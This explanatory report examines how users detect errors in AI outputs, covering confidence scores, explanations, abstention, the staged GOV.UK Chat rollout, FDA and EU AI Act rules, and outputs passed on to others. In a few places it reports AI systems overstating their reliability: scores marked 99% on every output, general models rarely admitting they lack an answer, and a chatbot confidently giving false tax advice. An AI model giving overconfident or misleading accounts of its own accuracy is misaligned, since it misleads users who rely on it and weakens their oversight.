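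Peters and Scharlau cite two tests of disclaimers for language models. In one, a disclaimer before the conversation did not change people's attitudes to the model's output. In the other, disclaimers reduced overreliance among learners. Peters and Scharlau suggest that this may be because the disclaimers stayed on the screen throughout. Providers could easily copy that design.

A disclaimer on the screen might change what users do. Terms of use may contain similar wording, but a clause that makes users responsible for verifying every output mainly affects who pays for an error. Agreeing to it does not help a member of the public catch more errors or lose less from them. If courts enforce the clause, the provider has less to lose from errors and less reason to reduce them. The same clause is more reasonable in a contract with a law firm, which can require its lawyers to look up every citation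 and give them time to do it.

### What a confidence score should mean

A confidence score is calibrated if outputs with a given score are right as often as the score indicates. Of 100 answers marked 80%, about 80 should be right. Chance alone will often produce anything from 72 to 88, so an organisation that finds 75 right answers has not shown that the system is overconfident. If it finds 60, it has good reason to think the system is overconfident.

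The checking rule shows how much a score can help or harm. Suppose again that a system is wrong 5% of the time. A calibrated score assigns 80% confidence to one output in five and 98.75% to the rest, while an overconfident score assigns 99% to every output. The table shows the expected loss per output for the three users from the earlier example, if each takes the score at face value and chooses the best action on that basis.

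| User | No score | Calibrated score | Every output marked 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained clerk | 5.38 | 4.86 | 10 |
| Member of the public | 10 | 5.20 | 10 |
| Expert | 10 | 4.56 | 10 |

The overconfident score is worse for the clerk than no score, because it leads them to check nothing when they would otherwise check everything. It makes no difference to the other two, who accept every output even without a score. The calibrated score helps the member of the public much more than it helps the clerk. The member of the public still can't check outputs effectively, but they can ignore those marked 80% and accept the rest. They would need to know that 80% is too low for their purpose, which few people could work out from the number alone. A provider could state the conclusion instead, for example "Do not rely on this answer for a medical decision".

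Good calibration is not enough to make a score useful. A system that is right 95% of the time and marks every output 95% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help users tell which outputs are wrong. A score can also be accurate overall but misleading for some users. Suppose 60 of the 100 answers marked 80% concern common diseases and 54 of those are right, while 40 concern rare diseases and 26 of those are right. In total, 80 of the 100 answers are right, but a patient with a rare disease has a 35% chance of a wrong answer, not 20%. An organisation should therefore test calibration separately for each kind of case its users bring.

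### Labels that fit and labels that mislead

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to accurate and misleading confidence labels. The study gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered alone, then saw advice from a scripted AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles (high confidence when it was right, low when it was wrong), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

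Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with fitting labels (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on those with reversed labels (0 to 4). People were more likely to give up a right answer when wrong advice came with high confidence. When right advice came with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer were much more likely to keep it than to switch. Understating a system's confidence is therefore not a safe option for developers, because users then reject good advice.

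The labels that Fregosi and colleagues call "calibrated" are much more accurate than calibration requires. When a calibrated system marks 100 answers at 80%, about 20 of them should be wrong. The labels in the experiment matched whether each answer was correct, which would require a system that can recognise all its own errors. The gain of 20 points is therefore closer to a best case than to what a real calibrated score would achieve.

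The experiment also did not include unlabelled advice, so it cannot show whether a reversed label is worse than no label. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, and the researchers acknowledge that differences in difficulty may have affected the results.

Participants rated advice as more useful when it was labelled high-confidence than when it was labelled low-confidence (2.48 and 1.87 on a four-point scale). Ratings differed much less between appropriate and inappropriate labels (2.21 and 2.09). A vendor that chooses labels by customer satisfaction could easily end up with an overconfident system.

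One can also argue for deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people sometimes made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was. If users habitually discount good advice, an inflated score can offset their caution. But the right amount of inflation would differ between users, and inflated scores would mislead those who had learned to take the number literally, such as a clerk who follows written thresholds. Anyone who discovered the exaggeration would also have reason to ignore the scores altogether.

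Labels such as "high" and "medium" confidence are easier to read than numbers but harder to apply consistently. Fregosi and colleagues note that researchers have treated 75% as high confidence in one study and medium in another. An employer can avoid this by turning the scores into instructions. The trained clerk's screen could show "accept" for scores above 98.3%, "check" for scores from 78% to 98.3%, and "discard" for scores below 78%, provided that the scores are calibrated for the clerk's own cases.

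### A traffic light for physicians

In the earlier Lahore trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, planted errors lowered trained physicians' scores. The same research group then tested a safeguard in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The researchers randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Everyone worked on six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, but the researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families.

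Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be barely noticeable or quite large. If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 15 points on those cases.

The trial cannot separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light, because the same physicians received both. The light seems more likely to have helped, since a benchmark figure is the same for every case and cannot show which three were flawed. A high benchmark figure would also have been misleading, because half the recommendations were wrong. But the figure might have affected how seriously physicians took the light, and only a trial with separate groups could test this.

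The physician will see a green light for a bad recommendation if all three models miss the error. Suppose each model misses one bad recommendation in five. If their failures are independent, all three will miss the same error only 0.8% of the time. If they always fail on the same recommendations, that rises to 20%. Models from different families may share errors because developers train them on much of the same text.

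Planted errors may make the light look better than it would be in practice. Researchers wrote these errors into the recommendations, so the rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes an error of its own, perhaps because of a popular misconception in the medical literature, the other models are more likely to agree with it. Before adopting such a light, a hospital should test how often the light turns green for errors the system really makes.

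The physicians in this trial had medical knowledge and AI training, so a red light could prompt them to reconsider the diagnosis. A patient at home who sees a red light can only discount the answer and look elsewhere.

### Explanations instead of scores

An explanation gives an expert more to examine than a probability score does. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats for AI output in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI help. The others saw output from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

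| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI help (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (not statistically significant) |
| List of five | 65% for the first diagnosis, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians recognise and correct the model's errors, but their results only partly support this. GPT-4 was more accurate in that format, so the radiologists received better advice. The format's advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, but it was no longer significant when they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. They note that this comparison also removes the cases where AI support made the most difference.

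Step-by-step reasoning does not seem to have helped the radiologists reject GPT-4's wrong diagnoses. They followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with such reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% of those with little or no explanation, although the wrong cases were not identical. They also followed right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) as when it was sound (90.8%). This suggests that many judged whether the diagnosis fitted the scan and paid less attention to the reasoning.

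The list of five diagnoses did worst, even though it shows uncertainty most openly. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options can make a list look complete, so physicians stop thinking of others. The right diagnosis was missing from the list in one case out of five. A list might work better with a probability for each diagnosis and for "none of these", but the experiment did not test this.

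### Adapting the message to the user

The same message may help one user and harm another, depending on how much each already trusts the system. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) had laypeople answer school science questions and doctors diagnose written cases, with advice mostly from a simulated AI. After each of the 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

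The researchers then varied the message according to the latest trust rating. If the rating was below 5, participants saw an explanation that supported the advice. If it was above 8, they saw reasons why the advice might be wrong. This reduced both kinds of error in both tasks. Showing the explanations all the time was less useful, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions worse.

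In a further test, laypeople received advice from a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. The figures cover cases where the person initially disagreed with the model and their trust was either low or high.

| | Same message for everyone | Message adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer right | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Rejected right advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

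These results come from small groups of 30 laypeople or 20 doctors. The adapted messages could also change people's trust, so the moments of low or high trust may have come from different kinds of people in the two groups.

A compulsory ten-second wait before the final answer reduced overreliance when trust was high, but showing a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did not reduce underreliance when trust was low. The message was also false, since the AI did no additional thinking, so providers should not use it even if it works.

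Outside an experiment, few people would rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent accuracy and similar data, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust. Giving doubtful users supporting reasons also raises their trust when their doubts may be justified. A bank could use the same technique to talk hesitant customers into a loan. It would be safer to use a calibrated confidence score as well, so that users see supporting reasons only when the advice is likely to be right.

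An employer could apply a simpler version without tracking anyone's trust. If records show that a clerk misses many seeded errors, the software could add a pause or a counterargument to outputs with low confidence scores. If the clerk rejects too many correct outputs, the software could show the evidence for outputs with high scores.

### When the system gives no answer

A refusal to answer requires the least interpretation because the user has no output to judge. In effect, the developer has set a threshold for the confidence score and withheld every answer below it. If the scores overstate the system's accuracy, it will refuse too rarely, and users will never see the scores that might have revealed the problem.

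*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how an AI's refusals to give advice affect people's response to the advice it does give. The analysis covered 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions. Each decision had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The other saw "No advice available" on two of the first six decisions. Both groups received advice on the last two.

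The researchers classed participants as experts if they were among the 30% who rated their own financial skills highest. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two problems.

| | AI always gave advice | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The fall among the others was not statistically significant, but the two groups' responses differed significantly. Self-rated experts seem to have grown tired of constant advice. When the AI always gave advice, acceptance among those whose first choice was poor fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session. When it sometimes abstained, their acceptance stayed roughly level, at 60.6% before the first abstention and 67.2% afterwards.

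Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to mental effort, because self-rated experts found the task less demanding when the AI sometimes abstained. But they estimate that the reduced effort accounted for only about 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point difference in acceptance. They also measured effort only after the decisions, so they cannot show that the reduction in effort came before them.

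The experiment does not show how many errors abstention prevents, because all of the AI's advice was good and it abstained at random, although participants had read that it would advise when its input was likely to help. If an AI is sometimes wrong, experts who accept more of its advice could also follow more bad advice. The result suggests that radiologists might take an AI's marks more seriously if it did not comment on every scan, but that would need a test with radiologists and real errors.

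For a member of the public, a refusal to answer is much more useful if it comes with a reason and a next step. "No advice available" could mean that the system is unsure, that the question is outside its scope, or that the provider does not allow an answer. Someone who asks about a rash and gets only "I don't know" may do nothing about it. A more useful reply would add that the system cannot distinguish between two conditions from a description, and that a pharmacist could look at the rash today.

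The best threshold for abstaining also differs between users. With the invented figures used earlier, outputs stop being useful to a member of the public at an error rate of 9.1%, to the clerk at 22% and to the expert at 31%. A system that abstains at error rates above 9.1% withholds many suggestions the expert could use, while one that abstains only above 31% gives members of the public many answers they should ignore.

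A vendor that sells only to radiologists can set the threshold to suit them. A chatbot open to everyone would have to ask users how much they know, and their answers may be unreliable. In the finance experiment, self-rated experts who had chosen a poor option and always received advice rejected good recommendations more often than they accepted them.

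## Matching access and legal duties to the user group

A provider that does not know how well its users can judge an answer can still control who may use the system and what they can consult. Restricting access does not make the model more accurate, but it can reduce the number of errors that users miss. If 1,000 outputs contained 50 errors, then at the detection rates used earlier, trained clerks would miss 15 of them and members of the public would miss 40. Professionals may also encounter fewer errors if they give the model more complete descriptions of their cases, because the model then has better input.

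Laws and official guidance also treat user groups differently. US rules on medical software depend partly on whether a professional or a patient receives the recommendation, and the European Union's AI Act relies heavily on organisations that can train and supervise their staff.

### Four forms of access control

| Form of access | Risk it lowers | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Untrained people act on errors with nobody to ask | Errors that staff miss, or pass on to customers |
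| Professional verification at sign-up | Laypeople act on outputs that only a specialist can judge | Errors that specialists miss through haste or misplaced trust |
| Staged opening to the public | An undiscovered fault affects many people at once | Faults that are too rare for a pilot, or that affect people who were not in it |
| Access to sources | Users have no means of testing a doubtful answer | Users who never open the sources, and mistakes or gaps in the sources |

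An organisation that keeps a tool internal can train everyone who uses it, log the errors they find and withdraw it within minutes. This protection is weaker if staff use the tool to draft letters to customers, who then receive its errors without having had the training.

Professional verification usually means checking a licence number. A licence shows that someone qualified in a profession, but not that they know the subject they are asking about. A dermatologist who asks about an unusual heart rhythm may be closer in knowledge to a well-read member of the public than to a cardiologist. A licence also doesn't show whether the user knows where the system makes mistakes or has time to check its answers.

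Opening access in stages limits how many people encounter a fault before the provider finds it. If one answer in 1,000 contains a dangerous error, a 60-question test has about a 6% chance of producing at least one. A pilot with 20,000 questions would produce about 20, but someone would still have to recognise them among the 20,000 answers.

Access to sources can change what a user should do. At an error rate of 10%, the member of the public in the earlier example does best by ignoring the output, with an average loss of 18. If a link to a reliable source raises the share of errors they catch from 20% to 60%, checking becomes the better choice, with an average loss of 11.8. Someone who accepts the answer without opening the link still loses 20 on average.

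### Opening GOV.UK Chat in stages

The UK's Government Digital Service spent almost three years developing a chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, and opening it to the public. The chatbot answers questions on topics such as tax, benefits and visas. It searches the guidance on GOV.UK, the government's website, and passes the most relevant passages to a language model, which uses them to write an answer.

The Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes testing with progressively larger groups of users. The first three phases were internal, and colleagues from across government tried to make the system respond in ways it shouldn't. A dozen users then tested it, followed by 1,000 invited users. Experts assessed a sample of answers and found them not accurate enough for GOV.UK. They also saw a few hallucinations, mostly in response to ambiguous or inappropriate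 questions.

Some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. The Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024) lists three mistaken beliefs the team found among users. Some thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, some thought it could not be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, and some thought they would notice any error. Users would probably not have held the second belief about a chatbot from an unknown company, so a trusted organisation may have to work harder than others to make its users cautious.

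The designers first put a short warning on the start page, then on its own page, but neither worked well enough. They replaced it with a series of timed messages explaining hallucination, after which users had to choose "I understand" or "tell me more". With this version, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate, a much higher share than before, although the team had also changed how it asked the question. Even participants who understood this might still not check the answers.

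The designers also added links to the pages the chatbot used, under the heading "check this answer". The team had originally listed these pages for its own use, then noticed that test users followed them for reassurance or more detail. The links make checking much easier than starting a new search. But if the chatbot has retrieved the wrong page, the answer may match its source and still not apply to the user.

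Two public pilots followed, and the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports the results. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a web version. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90% at the latest. The assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and many failing answers were incomplete rather than false.

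The chatbot now answers 88% of questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies to the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 12 get none.

Several changes between the pilots and the wider release reduced different kinds of error. In the web pilot, some people phrased questions in ways the chatbot could not answer confidently, so the team let it ask for clarification. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that the team improved the search to favour current, relevant pages and had the model give a partial answer when the guidance did not cover the whole question. Separate filters now block inappropriate questions and check answers before users see them. The team also credits better underlying models, so the rise in accuracy does not show how much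 the staged approach contributed.

Satisfaction barely moved in the meantime: it was just under 65% in the 2023 survey and 64% among app users, apparently from only 45 responses. These surveys are too small to detect a modest change, but they suggest that a provider should not substitute satisfaction ratings for expert grading of the answers.

The pilots could still have missed rare errors. In the web pilot, the team manually scored 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. If the team chose the pairs at random and one answer in 1,000 contained a particular serious error, the team had about a 66% chance of seeing at least one example. Automated checks covered more answers, but they detect only the kinds of error they were designed to detect.

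According to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), all users of the GOV.UK app received access on 26 March 2026, without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions. At the app pilot's error rate, up to 1,500 of the answers would have fallen short of the standard and could have misled somebody, more than five times as many as in the pilot (up to 267).

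Tax expert Dan Neidle, the founder of Tax Policy Associates, soon found errors, as LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* describes. He asked whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that it would not, because the scheme had no upper income limit. Parents actually lose the benefit when their income goes above £100,000, so a reader who believed the reason could lose it with the next small pay rise. Neidle chose his questions to test the chatbot, so his results do not give an error rate. But he could recognise a false statement that most parents would have no reason to doubt, especially as it was good news.

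An accurate answer can also mislead. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* gives the example of someone who asks whether they start to pay tax when they earn £12,570 a year. The chatbot answers no, which is correct, but they would pay tax on anything they earn above that amount.

The app's access restrictions are unrelated to users' ability to judge an answer. Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access* reports that the app requires a fairly recent phone or tablet. On Android, people who navigate with an external keyboard could not select individual links within the chatbot's answers, according to the app's accessibility statement of March 2026. This made it harder for them to check the same answers that other users received.

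### US rules for clinicians' software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A law passed in 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software that supports clinical decisions. The agency explains how it interprets this exclusion in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that it revised on 6 January 2026 and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. Software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

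- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

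The FDA recommends that vendors meet the last criterion by describing in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also recommends that the output include anything unusual about the particular case, such as a missing test result. Vendors may meet the criterion in other ways.

One of the FDA's examples is software that reads a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and doctors have enough time to consider its suggestions. The software still counts as a device because doctors cannot see which information it uses, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or what influenced a particular recommendation. A large training set does not help a doctor judge whether a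 suggestion suits their patient.

Whether the FDA oversees software also depends on how urgent the decision is. The FDA may not oversee software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it does oversee software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. It reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of an urgent recommendation, and that automation bias increases when there is no time to consider other information.

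In January 2026 the FDA also said it does not intend to enforce the device rules for some software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list. Such software normally fails the third criterion, but it now qualifies for this exception if only one option is clinically appropriate and it meets all the other requirements. Vendors therefore don't have to add poor options to a list to escape regulation.

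The criteria depend on what the software enables professionals to do and do not require proof that they do it. Many of the radiologists in the earlier experiment with GPT-4's explanations, for example, seem to have paid little attention to its reasoning. A hospital that buys software outside the FDA's oversight should therefore measure how many of the software's errors staff catch, because the FDA will not have reviewed its accuracy.

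The exclusion also does not cover most of the imaging tools described earlier. Software that marks possible tumours on a mammogram is analysing a medical image, so it counts as a device even if only expert radiologists use it.

### One product in two versions

Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers cannot use the exclusion from device status, however clearly it explains them. The FDA's examples of software that can qualify include a program that analyses a patient's medical information and suggests to a clinician which class of over-the-counter allergy drug is likely to work best. If the vendor used the same model in a version for people who buy their own allergy tablets, that version would be a device, even if its recommendation were identical.

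The vendor of a consumer version can no longer argue that a professional will examine the basis of the recommendation. However, the FDA does not review every consumer version before sale, because it has separate policies for low-risk software and chooses not to enforce the device rules for some functions.

The two versions should also handle likely errors differently. In the earlier example with calibrated scores, one output in five was much more likely to be wrong than the others. The clinician version should show these outputs with a warning, because a clinician can check them, while the consumer version should withhold them and refer the person to a pharmacist.

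Giving both groups the same version would serve one of them badly. In that example, consumers who received and accepted every suggestion would have an expected loss of 10 instead of 5.20. If clinicians received only the low-risk suggestions, their expected loss would rise from 4.56 to 5.20. Rewriting the clinicians' version in simpler words would not solve the problem, because consumers would understand the risky suggestions better but would be no better at judging them.

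Offering separate clinician and consumer versions only works if people use the version meant for them. A patient who borrows a clinician's account receives suggestions that the consumer version would have withheld. Verification at sign-up does not prevent this. A vendor that learns of the sharing could at least stop presenting the account as evidence that only professionals see the output.

The FDA is considering how to treat generative AI, which can move from general information to specific instructions within one conversation. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper that suggests assessing risk by two factors. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes these as how much the device does, from giving information to acting on its own, and how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. The agency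 also asks whether outputs for patients are inherently riskier than those for professionals.

According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, the paper also acknowledges that some users may be unable to identify wrong outputs. It asks whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes information for patients any less directive. The experiments on general warnings give little reason to think it does. These are still only questions, and National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a statement of policy. The comment period ended on 19 October 2026.

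### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers, which develop systems or put them on the market under their own name, and on deployers, which use them for work. Someone who asks a chatbot a question for personal reasons is neither. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits.

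Article 4 of the 2024 Act applies more widely, requiring providers and deployers of any AI system to do their best to ensure that their staff have sufficient AI literacy, given the staff's knowledge and training and the people the system affects. It does not prescribe a course or a test. An employer could settle for a lecture and a certificate, although the evidence on training suggests that it would learn more from testing staff with seeded errors.

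For high-risk systems, several articles together cover most of the chain from the model's errors to the user's check:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Instructions that enable deployers to interpret outputs, including the system's limitations and known circumstances that create risks |
| 14 | Provider, with measures for the deployer to carry out | A design that people can oversee effectively, and help for overseers to interpret, override or stop the system and stay aware of automation bias |
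| 15 | Provider | An appropriate level of accuracy, stated in the instructions with the measures used |
| 26 | Deployer | Use according to the instructions, and overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

The stated accuracy gives a deployer a starting value for p in the checking rule, but it is an average and may not match the deployer's own cases. Article 13 partly addresses this by requiring providers, where appropriate, to state the system's performance for particular groups of people. A careful deployer would still check a sample of the system's outputs on its own cases.

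Article 26 matches the division between domain expertise, system literacy and procedural skill unusually closely. Competence and training are not enough if a junior employee has no authority to overrule the system, or if "support" does not include time to read the file. However, the Act sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. One employer's trained overseer could catch 70% of errors and another's only 20%.

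The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments known as the Digital Omnibus had entered into force on 27 July and postponed the high-risk duties. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Article 4 took effect in February 2025, but the European Commission's proposal for the amendments would have replaced the employer's duty with one for the Commission and member states to encourage AI literacy. Employers should therefore check the amended text to see what Article 4 now requires.

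These articles offer much less to members of the public who use a chatbot at home. A general chatbot that explains how to apply for a benefit is probably not high-risk, because it does not decide who receives the benefit. Its provider must make clear that users are dealing with an AI system, but nobody has to appoint a competent person to oversee the conversation.

### The UK government's risk scores

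The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) is voluntary guidance for teams that buy, build or run AI systems in the public sector. Teams using it score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. A likelihood below 5% scores 1, and one above 80% scores 5. They compare the result with the level of risk their department has agreed to accept.

They then choose whether to avoid the risk, limit it, transfer it to a third party or accept it. Avoiding a risk resembles discarding an output under the checking rule, limiting it resembles checking the output, and accepting it means the same in both. Transferring a risk has no direct equivalent in the rule. It makes sense if a specialist can manage the risk better. Otherwise, like a clause in the terms of use, it mainly changes who pays for an error.

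The likelihood bands are too wide to set a threshold for checking. The trained clerk in the earlier example should accept outputs with an error rate of 1% and check those with a rate of 4%, yet both rates score 1. Teams also have to decide whether they are scoring a single answer or all the answers together. If one answer in 1,000 contains a serious error with an impact of 4, the risk for a single answer scores 1 × 4 = 4. The risk of at least one such error in 15,000 answers scores 5 × 4 = 20, because it is almost certain. Both calculations are correct, but a department that uses the first for a public chatbot and the second for a much safer internal tool could approve the chatbot and reject the tool.

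The toolkit allows departments to weight risks differently for internal systems. It suggests that these may raise fewer concerns about money and more about transparency and people's ability to contest an output. Keeping a system internal does not protect the people its outputs affect. The toolkit also has teams repeat the assessment as systems change, just as the error rate needs to be re-estimated after every model update.

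The toolkit leaves far more to each department than the AI Act does. It can cover a public chatbot that the Act would not classify as high-risk, but a department breaks no law by ignoring the toolkit.

### People with no professional to ask

Restricting a system to professionals does not help people who cannot see a professional. Someone who has to wait three weeks for an appointment may prefer an answer that is right nine times out of ten to no answer. In a survey by the comparison service Uswitch, described in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026), 43% cited speed and 41% cost as reasons to prefer a chatbot to a qualified professional. In the same survey, 23% of AI users said wrong advice from a chatbot had caused them a real problem. The survey was commercial and relied on people's own accounts, so its figures are rough.

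The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, makes a similar argument about regulation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, and it mentions AI's potential to expand care in underserved communities. The Chamber's members would profit from easier access to the market, but the concern may still be valid.

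The checking rule shows when the argument holds. With the original figures, a member of the public who cannot check chatbot outputs should ignore those with an error rate above 9.1%. If they have no access to a professional, a right answer may be worth 100 instead of 20, which raises the limit to 33%. But errors can also be more harmful without a professional, because nobody will notice the mistake. If the harm from an error grows from 200 to 1,000, the limit falls back to 9.1%.

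The best reply to the objection is to restrict what people can use a system for instead of who can use it. GOV.UK Chat is open to everyone with the app, but its designers instructed it to provide information from official guidance and not advice. A health chatbot could likewise explain a diagnosis that a doctor has already made, but decline to judge whether chest pain needs urgent care. Many people would then get useful information without the answers most likely to harm them.

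However, it is hard to keep information separate from advice. Neidle complained that GOV.UK Chat gives the impression of providing advice, and a parent who asks about their own salary will naturally treat the reply as an answer about their own case. Refusals also have to direct users to help they can get. Telling someone to see a doctor is of little use if they have been trying to for a month, but the number of a free nurse line might help. The Government Digital Service plans eventually to transfer users from the chatbot to departmental staff.

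A restriction can even do harm if people turn to a worse system. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* describes Open Data Institute tests that used more than 22,000 prompts. The general models gave many correct answers, but the quality of their answers varied, especially on specialised questions, and they rarely indicated that they lacked an answer. If a government closed its own chatbot because one answer in ten was inadequate, some users would turn to these models instead.

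### When an output reaches someone else

Access controls apply to the person who operates a system, but that person often passes the output on to someone else. For example, a health worker might repeat a chatbot's advice to a family, or a university adviser might use AI to plan a student's courses. The recipient never signed up for the system and may not know it was involved.

*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026) examines how people who receive advice respond when AI corrects their adviser's mistake. The analysis covered 157 people recruited online, who played students planning their courses with an adviser and could not check the plan themselves. In three of the six versions of the scenario, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser at first missed it. The adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, found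 it by consulting an AI assistant, or received an automatic alert from the assistant. Every participant ended up with a valid plan.

Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use the same adviser again, even though the mistake did no harm. They did not trust the AI assistant more for catching the mistake. It also made no significant difference whether the adviser consulted the assistant or the assistant intervened automatically, although the study could have missed a small effect.

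The researchers conclude that recipients continue to hold the human expert responsible. This is an interpretation, because they measured trust and not responsibility. The AI was also right every time it intervened, so the experiment did not test what happens when an adviser passes on an AI error. The recipient would probably blame the adviser, but another experiment would have to show this.

The results suggest that an adviser may lose a student's trust if the student sees the AI correct a mistake, but may keep it by hiding the correction. Advisers therefore have a reason to check privately, which is harmless, or to avoid recording their mistakes, which would leave the university without the error log it needs. A university could reduce this problem by having advisers check plans before discussing them and by not using the log to punish advisers.

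Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of many high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes or supports decisions about them. Under the UK toolkit, teams also consider whether affected people can contest an output or seek redress. Neither measure helps much if recipients don't realize something is wrong, so the person who passes on the output has to do most of the checking.

That person should use the recipient's loss as C in the checking rule. A wrong course plan may embarrass an adviser for ten minutes but may cost the student another year of tuition fees. The warnings also have to reach the recipient with the output. If the adviser's screen shows a plan with an amber light and a link to the degree rules, but the adviser copies only the list of courses into an email, the student gets neither the warning nor the link. The adviser should check an amber plan before sending it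 and include the link to the rules so that the student can check it too.
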